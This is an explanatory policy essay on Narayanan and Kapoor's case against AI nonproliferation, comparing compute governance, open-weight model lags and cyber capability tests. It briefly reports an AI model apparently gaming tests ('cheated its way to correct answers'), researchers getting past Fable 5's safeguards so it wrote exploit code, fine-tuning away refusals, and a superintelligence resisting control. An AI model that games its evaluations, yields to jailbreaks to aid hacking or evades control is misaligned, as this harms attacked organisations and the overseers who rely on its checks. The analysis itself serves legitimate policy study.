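# Narayanan and Kapoor's critique of nonproliferation as an AI safety strategy

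## What nonproliferation means in AI policy

In AI policy, nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where treaties, inspections and sometimes force have kept nuclear weapons to a small number of states. For AI, the methods include export controls on chips, licenses for companies that train large models, and bans on publishing models for anyone to download. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, have argued against this approach since 2023. In their view, such restrictions are hard to enforce, fail badly when someone gets around them, and concentrate power. They favor resilience, the capacity of a society or system to withstand and adapt to harm, which people have to build before the harm occurs. Defenders of restriction reply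 that some harms are too large for a society to withstand.

Developers train and run AI models on computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialized chips. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever has the weights can run and modify the model, so a developer that wants to keep control keeps the model closed, holding the weights on its own servers and selling access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and the best of them are closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts leading closed models less than a year ahead of leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the usual lag at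 only several months.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give three examples of nonproliferation: export controls on hardware or software that limit a country's ability to build, acquire or operate powerful AI; licensing requirements for building or distributing it; and prohibitions on open-weight models, whose further spread nobody can control. They also use the word for a mindset. Control over an AI system can rest with governments, the model's developer, companies that build applications on the model, organizations that deploy those applications, or end users. Someone with the nonproliferation mindset puts control as close to government as possible, while someone with the resilience mindset usually puts it as close to the user as possible. In this broader sense, a developer also practices nonproliferation when it removes dual-use knowledge from a model or stops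 customers from training it further on their own data. Because the term covers such different measures, an objection to banning open weights may not apply to tracking chips.

### The case for keeping capabilities from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), makes the strongest case for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. They want nonproliferation to shut out terrorists and small pariah states, and fear above all that such groups will use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure.

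Advocates of nonproliferation base their argument on the most dangerous users of AI rather than typical ones. Until now, killing on a very large scale has required rare expertise, and very few people have had both the wish and the skill. A model that works as an expert virologist removes the need for the skill. Attackers also keep an advantage in some domains even when defenders have the same tools. A new pathogen, for example, can spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine.

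A hypothetical example shows why access matters so much on this view. Suppose 100 people are able to make a pandemic pathogen, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one release that year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100, or about 1 percent. If 10,000 people with the same disposition have this ability, the chance rises to about 63 percent. If a single release kills millions, it does so even when the other 9,999 people never misuse the ability.

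The argument is open to challenge because the sum leaves out defense. If the same AI also improves vaccines, surveillance and the screening of suspicious purchases, fewer attempts will succeed, and wider access might not lead to more deaths. The argument from Hendrycks and colleagues therefore requires attackers to have an advantage over defenders in at least one catastrophic domain.

Advocates of nonproliferation propose denying access at three points, each with a precedent in the control of weapons of mass destruction. The first, compute security, would treat high-end chips roughly as governments treat fissile material. Officials would monitor shipments, keep inventories, report suspicious consignments to allies and verify that obsolete chips are out of service, while chipmakers would add firmware that reveals a chip's location. The approach relies on chips being physical goods that customs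 officers can count and that come largely from Taiwan.

Information security protects the weights of the most advanced models. A thief who copies them avoids the whole cost of training, so developers have to patch the known holes in their systems and guard against insiders, including employees who might leak a model out of conviction. In *On the rationality of deterring ASI* (2025), a commentary on the paper, Hendrycks says this protection should be able to stop non-state thieves and insiders. Keeping out a determined superpower would be better still, but he calls that a daunting and arguably much less crucial task.

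AI security deals with misuse by a model's customers. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks who its customers are and looks for signs of misuse, much as DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), regards nonproliferation as ordinary and obviously wise policy, but is not convinced that safeguards inside a model can withstand manipulation. At the time, no developer could stop users from getting around a model's refusals without making the model far less useful to everyone else.

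Publishing a model's weights defeats much of this scheme, which is why open models are central to the dispute. Anyone can download the weights, so protecting them from theft no longer helps, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. Only compute security remains, and it is weaker here because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish nonproliferation from two other aims that use some of the same tools, deterrence and competitiveness. Deterrence is directed at rival great powers. A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten to sabotage the rival's project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Competitiveness is meant to strengthen the nation, for example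 by building chip factories at home.

The same export controls can serve different goals. A government may withhold chips from China to stay ahead of it, and from a terrorist group to prevent an attack. Hendrycks points out that powerful states can deter one another, and that each benefits when the others keep track of their own chips, just as the United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its fissile material. Nobody can reliably deter a terrorist group. Controls could therefore fail to hold back China and still be useful against small groups, and the United States could have a comfortable lead while small groups still had access to chips. Much of the public debate about chip controls concerns the American lead over China.

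### How the critique developed

Narayanan and Kapoor had made much of their case before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In a June 2023 post, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they responded to proposals from OpenAI and others to license developers of the most powerful models. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, that falling training costs would soon create too many developers to police, and that licensing would entrench a handful of companies while providing a delay of a few years at most.

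In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor turned from the question of who builds a model to whether a model can detect misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* argued that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, so the main defenses against misuse have to sit outside the model. It made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, combined both arguments with a general account of how technology changes society and proposed resilience as the alternative to nonproliferation.

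The latest of the four texts, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They answer that such restrictions, which are precautionary and often imposed outside the normal process of government, have large downsides and gain little time.

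Their estimate of that time fell from a few years in 2023 to a few months in 2026. Their tone toward some restrictions has also softened. In 2025 they listed export controls first among nonproliferation measures. In the May 2026 essay they call chip export controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, though a weak way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely. They also accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They now see some value in delay, and perhaps always did, but they object to making it the main defense.

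### What the "normal technology" thesis contributes

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they expect it to change a great deal. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organizations then slowly reorganize to get the benefit. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too. They also doubt that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is a coherent idea, because they think the fair comparison for an AI system is a group of people who have their own AI tools.

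If AI's benefits and harms arise when someone deploys it, not when a laboratory trains it, then lawmakers, regulators and the organizations that use AI have many places to intervene after a model exists. Restricting the model is then one option among several, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is usually a poor one.

Slow adoption does not protect society from misuse. A hospital that wants to use AI in diagnosis has to test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators, while an extortionist can start using it immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the May 2026 essay that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption. Their case on misuse rests instead on the offense-defense balance (whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on society's ability to build resilience. They had already written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal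 technology* (September 2025) that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other, and Thompson did so.

Slow adoption is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misalignment, meaning an AI system that acts against the intent of its developer or user. They expect organizations to try a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, and to notice if it misbehaves. But slow adoption may weaken their case on misuse, because schools, small utilities and local governments adopt new defenses as slowly as they adopt everything else, and their attackers don't have the same constraint. Statistics showing that firms adopt AI slowly are therefore no reason to worry less about a bioterrorist or a criminal hacker.

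### The dilemma they concede

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their preferred policies could turn out badly if they are wrong about what AI is. If AI remains a normal technology, they argue, open models and dispersed control make society safer, because more defenders have good tools and no company or government holds too much power. But if someone builds a superintelligence that resists control, the same openness would make it harder to contain, because no authority could watch every copy or shut it down. Nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also make the market more concentrated, which brings its own risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tension "inescapable" and doubt that a compromise would work.

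Policy analysts normally compare options by estimating how likely each future is, multiplying by how good or bad it would be, and comparing the totals. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI catastrophe. Car insurers can set premiums because they have records of many past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds because they know the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such records or known set of possibilities, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that people with very different values could accept, and that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove false. Most of the policies they call resilience meet both criteria, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Promoting open models and competition among developers does not, so they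 put it in a separate category. They recommend pursuing it "cautiously" for now and being ready to change course if the trajectory of AI changes.

Mowshowitz also writes that nobody knows how much damage future systems will let a malicious user do, but reaches a different conclusion. Whether restriction would do more harm than going without it is still a question of fact, Mowshowitz argues, and governments have to answer it as best they can in advance. That means laying the groundwork for restriction now, because a government that waits until the danger is plain will either restrict in a hurry, with more harm to freedom and the economy, or find that it cannot restrict at all.

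Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to be ready to change course. A government that has allowed open releases can forbid future ones, but it cannot withdraw weights that people around the world have already copied. Changing course therefore works only if the warning comes before the release of the model that would justify a ban.

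## Whether access to a capability can be restricted for long

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2023 post that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement. A government that relies on licenses therefore has to find unlicensed training. One proposal is to have data centers report any customer who uses more than a set amount of compute. Lack of expertise won't stop people from evading such a rule, because several groups have published the full code and training method for large language models. The compute needed to reach any given level of ability also keeps falling, so a threshold that covers a dangerous training run today will not cover an equally dangerous one a few years later unless the government lowers it. Each time the government does so, it has to watch more companies in more countries.

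In the May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a weapon depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to do without. They see no such bottleneck in AI. Chips are the obvious candidate, but AI developers keep finding ways to use less compute, and bomb designers have made no similar yearly reductions in uranium.

### How fast training gets cheaper

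In their 2023 post, Narayanan and Kapoor used Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, to show how cheap training had become. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or 552,960 chip-hours. Amazon rented out such chips for $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, so the run would have cost about $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Narayanan and Kapoor put it at less than $1 million, which requires a rate below about $1.81, near the bottom of the range. That is plausible because bulk buyers generally pay less than the hourly price. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments, but many organizations could afford the training run even at $2.3 million.

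Image recognition shows the long-run trend. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train a classifier to the same performance fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months.

That rate probably understates the fall in price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a 97.7 percent reduction in the number of computing operations over the same years, which is the same factor of 44. The computing power that a dollar buys was also doubling about every two years, so the two trends together would halve the cost in dollars about every nine months. In another of the paper's examples, the cost of training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard set of images fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving roughly every six months.

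The same paper offers a rougher comparison for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That implies that training costs halve about every seven months, though the estimate rests on two data points, one of them a company's own claim. If the rate held, a $100 million training run would cost about $3 million three years later. More recent evidence concerns the cost of running models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year or less, a result included in its collection *Open-weight models*.

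### The reply from compute governance

People who want to govern AI through chips accept that costs fall. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is still easier to control than anything else that goes into a model, for four reasons:

- It is detectable. A frontier training cluster has tens of thousands of chips, draws dozens of megawatts and sits in a building that can cover several football fields.
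- It is excludable. People have to own chips or rent them, and an owner can refuse. Anyone who has a copy of an algorithm can pass it on.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

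All this concerns very large clusters. Sastry and colleagues say their approach is limited by algorithmic progress and by narrow but dangerous models that need little compute. They also recommend excluding small-scale computing to protect privacy. A regime based on their approach would probably ignore a training run of Falcon's size.

Pilz and colleagues explain why watching the largest clusters might still be worthwhile. In their model, a developer who invests *i* dollars in training compute gets an AI system with performance *p* = *f*(*i*). Over time, *f*(*i*) rises for every *i*, because a dollar buys more computing operations and the same number of operations yields more performance. This produces an access effect, in which the investment needed for a given performance falls and more developers can afford it. For example, a developer with $1 million can now do what used to take $10 million.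 It also produces a performance effect, in which a given investment buys a better system, so a developer with $1 billion can do something nobody has done before.

Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few large companies, which a government can identify and inspect. These companies lose their lead only if performance reaches a ceiling, as it has in reading handwritten digits, or if one of them publishes its model's weights. Pilz and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the capabilities will later spread, and say that defenses depend on how long that takes. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, they want governments to prepare restrictions early for capabilities that heavily favor attackers. If defenders can't use the extra time, however, these restrictions only postpone the harm.

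Lennart Heim, who worked on both papers, said in an interview at the end of 2024, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, that it was hard to build a national security case around specific capabilities, "because any given capability becomes easier to access over time." He defended export controls as a limit on quantity, since a country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, serve fewer users and put fewer AI agents to work on research. He did not think the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models came close to OpenAI's, showed that the controls had failed. The controls dated only from 2022, the first version had a loophole that took a year to close, and DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100 chips before the rules tightened.

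Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues, citing DeepSeek, that developers adapt by making their algorithms more efficient. The record since 2023 partly supports both this view and that of Pilz and colleagues. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model in that time came from the United States, as Pilz and colleagues would expect of the country with the most compute. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by more than 14. That lag might matter a good deal in a contest between states, but it is a short time to keep a weapon from terrorists.

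None of this work was written as a response to Narayanan and Kapoor. Derek Thompson did respond to them directly, but he focused on how dangerous AI is and was vague about what restrictions he wanted and how a government would enforce them.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, comes closest to a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She does not mention Narayanan and Kapoor and was replying to Hendrycks and colleagues. She accepts most of their account of the danger but rejects their conclusion that governments should try to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading.

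She bases this on a distinction between two kinds of target. A policy with a frontier target applies to the best systems at the time, which remain expensive and few. A policy with a fixed-capability target applies to one particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, which gets cheaper every year. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability problem because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack.

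Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that an AI task that requires a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

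Toner proposes to treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For instance, they might help power companies rework their security, or expand the screening of DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to the capability, and Toner approves of the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private until open equivalents arrive months or years later. A government can also lengthen it by getting earlier warning, through better forecasts and through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps toward a bioweapon.

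Toner acknowledges that this may not work. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Her argument also doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control. She sees more use in chip controls aimed at the frontier. They might limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, even though they can't stop anyone from putting eight in a basement.

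She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation, if pressed, would settle for delaying open releases by a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor now also accept that some delay can help. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how long the delay is and what the downsides of extending it are.

### How far open models trail

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated a delay of a few years before training became so cheap that a government could not police everyone able to pay for it. Their 2026 estimate of a few months is instead for the delay before somebody publishes a comparable model or sells access to one. That happens sooner because a person who downloads the weights pays nothing for the training.

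In 2026, three organizations measured how much earlier a closed model had reached the level of the best open one. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and has a separate index for hacking, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight models GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August.

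| Source | What it tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

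These figures support a lag of "a few months", or slightly more. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag on its tests shrank. Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose, from about three months in October 2025 to four.

None of this shows how long a terrorist group would need to build such a model on its own. The open models came from well-funded companies (CAISI gives Z.ai's market value as $65 billion), and attackers have them because those companies chose to publish them. If Z.ai and a few rivals stopped publishing their models, attackers would have to wait longer for new capabilities, but nobody has measured how much longer.

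Access to closed models may also help competitors catch up faster. According to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of two American models, a practice called distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If the researchers are right, American developers could gain some time by preventing customers from distilling their models. So "a few months" is how long capabilities take to spread under fairly permissive rules. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stricter rules would have to cover open weights and even paid access to capable models.

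### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, and gave it only to selected organizations so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make it do what the attacker wants. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after the Mythos Preview announcement and was free to download.

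Whether GLM-5.2 had caught up with leading American models depends on the task. The firms Graphistry and Semgrep found it on a par with them at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. But Epoch AI warns against confusing finding a flaw with exploiting it. A whole attack takes more than either, since the attacker has to move from one machine to the next until reaching the target.

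GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws. CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scored how powerful an exploit each model could build. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available points, and Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent.

The difference was even larger in whole attacks. AISI's main test simulates a company network with about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in three runs out of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a report by the security firm Irregular, found that the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

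Open models soon got further. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Fasano and colleagues describe it as strong at building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic sells competing closed models and has an interest in saying so, but others found much the same. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that the maker of Firefox had published but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct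 answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that it also succeeded at multistage attacks in Irregular's tests.

By this reckoning, the buffer for autonomous exploits lasted about four months, from April to August. It may have been a little longer, because Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If that gap is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, those models predate Mythos Preview.

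Tests of whole attacks can overstate or understate the danger a model poses. The simulated networks have no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real targets should be harder. But a criminal can step in where a model gets stuck. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

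Better software around a model can also make up for a weaker model, which is close to the sudden improvement Toner worried about. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program, cites the security researcher Niels Provos, who reproduced some of Mythos Preview's discoveries using older Claude models and a harness, a program that gives a model tools and memory and directs its work.

### What export controls can do about published weights

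In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's later models, and Anthropic could comply by switching them off. That isn't possible with an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work for these models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

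A government could try to restrict access by requiring a license before a company releases a model's weights, although the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 deliberately exempted published models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. An American licensing rule would also leave Z.ai and Moonshot free to publish from China.

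Chip controls could slow the training of the next Chinese open model and limit how many copies of the current one a country can run, since serving a popular model takes thousands of chips. They offer little protection against a small group. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, which an attacker can rent by the hour. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices.

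## Whether restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure

Narayanan and Kapoor think a delay of a few months has major drawbacks, which could outweigh its benefits. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because one shock can undo it. Someone might leak a model's weights, the training that keeps a model safe might fail, or an adversary might learn to train a comparable model. In the May 2026 essay, they add the possibility of a technical breakthrough that suddenly makes training cheap.

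When a restriction fails, the harm depends on what else the government has done. If it relied on restriction alone, hospitals and utilities face the new capability all at once and unprepared. If it used the time to prepare them, they lose only the rest of the delay. A government can therefore restrict a capability without creating this danger, as long as it doesn't rely on the restriction.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restriction diverts attention from other defenses, but their own account of American politics gives some reason to doubt this. They blame the federal government's neglect of resilience on veto points and procedures that have built up over decades, and say restrictions tempt officials because the executive branch can impose them alone. If so, restriction is more a result of the neglect than its cause, and dropping it might do little to strengthen other defenses.

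The three layers of control that Hendrycks and colleagues propose can fail together, so they may add less protection over a single layer than they appear to. Once a model's weights are stolen or published, neither the developer's security nor its safeguards against misuse work.

### Monoculture and other costs of concentration

If restrictions leave only a few developers in business, more applications will run on the same few models. Security researchers call this a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Microsoft Windows, which was targeted in the 2000s by worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Because so many computers ran Windows, a worm that exploited one flaw in it could spread almost anywhere. Similarly, someone who finds a way to make a model ignore its instructions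 may be able to attack every application built on that model.

A monoculture can make simultaneous failures more likely without raising the average amount of damage. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year, and the flaws are independent. On average, flaws will affect 10 percent of applications, whether they all use one model or are split evenly among five. But the chance that every application is exposed in the same year is 10 percent with one model and 1 in 100,000 with five. Variety is valuable if a society can cope with some failures but not with all of them at once. It is less valuable if the models share weaknesses, for example because developers trained them on similar data.

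Given the same numbers, having fewer models reduces the risk of misuse. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model with broken safeguards, and the chance that at least one of five fails is about 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single model. The monoculture argument is a good reason to want variety in the models that banks and hospitals depend on, but it does little to justify having more developers of models that could help someone make a weapon.

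Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. A government could reduce this problem by requiring the companies to give outside researchers such access. In their 2023 post on licensing, they warned that a few dominant developers would have too much influence over speech and over their own regulators. When millions of people write with the same assistant, its developer's decisions about what it will discuss affect all of them. A regulator that gets most of its expertise from a handful of companies may come to share their views.

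### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises *AI as Normal Technology* and agrees that it fits much of the evidence so far, but asks what happens if it is wrong. Others expect AI to start building better versions of itself, and Thompson cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, that this has a 60 percent chance of happening by 2028. Cars changed the world too, Thompson writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." If AI does improve itself, it could rapidly develop capabilities that strain economies, laws and governments.

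Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as support for extraordinary intervention. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give such interventions three marks:

- They are precautionary. The government acts on harms it expects, without clear evidence that they will occur. This is harder to justify when a less restrictive option exists.
- They burden people who are not responsible for the harm. A limit on what companies may release falls on the makers of a tool and its law-abiding users.
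- They bypass the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention need not have all three marks to count as extraordinary. The more it has, the stronger its justification should be.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer two precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also put export controls on encryption software, proposed backdoors to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

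Neither precedent settles the question for AI. Encryption mainly protects its users, and officials feared that it would make criminals harder to catch. A model that helps someone build a pathogen contributes to the harm more directly. The Feinstein bill arguably supports the case for restrictions, because Congress began with a sweeping ban and ended with a narrow rule aimed at the guilty. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention that the public accepted an expansion of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

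Narayanan and Kapoor fear most that restrictions on AI will escalate. A rule that delays proliferation by only a few months will disappoint its supporters, who may then ask for limits on open weights, approval of each new model and control over what researchers publish. Other powerful digital technologies will follow AI, so a government's emergency powers could become permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor want advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

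Some advocates have tried to set limits on restrictions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release for open-weight models, with the degree of openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Legislators could add a fixed threshold, a right of appeal and an expiry date. A later legislature could still loosen these limits and escalate the restrictions, but it would have to do so openly.

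Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose all regulation or want every model open. They see little extraordinary in voluntary testing before release, or in chip export controls, since countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods to keep a technical lead. In 2025 they supported transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents. They also wrote that governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses of AI, much as new curbs on automated trading followed the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. They acknowledge that closed models may have the advantage of being easier to monitor.

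### Whether a rule can be both unenforceable and stifling

The 2023 post described licensing as both unenforceable and bad for competition. Mowshowitz thought it very hard for both claims to be true, because a rule that nobody can enforce should not stifle anyone. However, a rule might hamper some developers without stopping enough of them.

Both claims can be true if the rule binds some people but not others. A company with offices and customers in the United States has to obey American law, but a foreign developer may not have to, and a criminal who has downloaded a model can ignore it. The rule then reduces legal competition without stopping the most worrying users. One of Mowshowitz's readers compared it to American restrictions on opiates, which have probably reduced total consumption but have also driven many people to illegal sellers.

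Restrictions on opiates probably reduce consumption, and a rule that binds only law-abiding AI companies would also have some effect, because dangerous capabilities tend to appear first at those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore can't dismiss restriction as infeasible. They have to show that the delay it causes is too short to justify the loss of competition, which may be true of some controls but not others.

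### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A test came in June 2026. On June 2, an executive order set up a voluntary process for testing frontier models and, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

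Amazon researchers then got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

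According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets it require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that it is a stretch to say Anthropic "released" the technology to users, because they see only a model's answers, never its weights or source code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier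 AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more favorable to the government. He found the legal framework at least plausible but wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process.

The controls lasted 18 days. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn them. On June 26 Commerce let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases and to report malicious activity.

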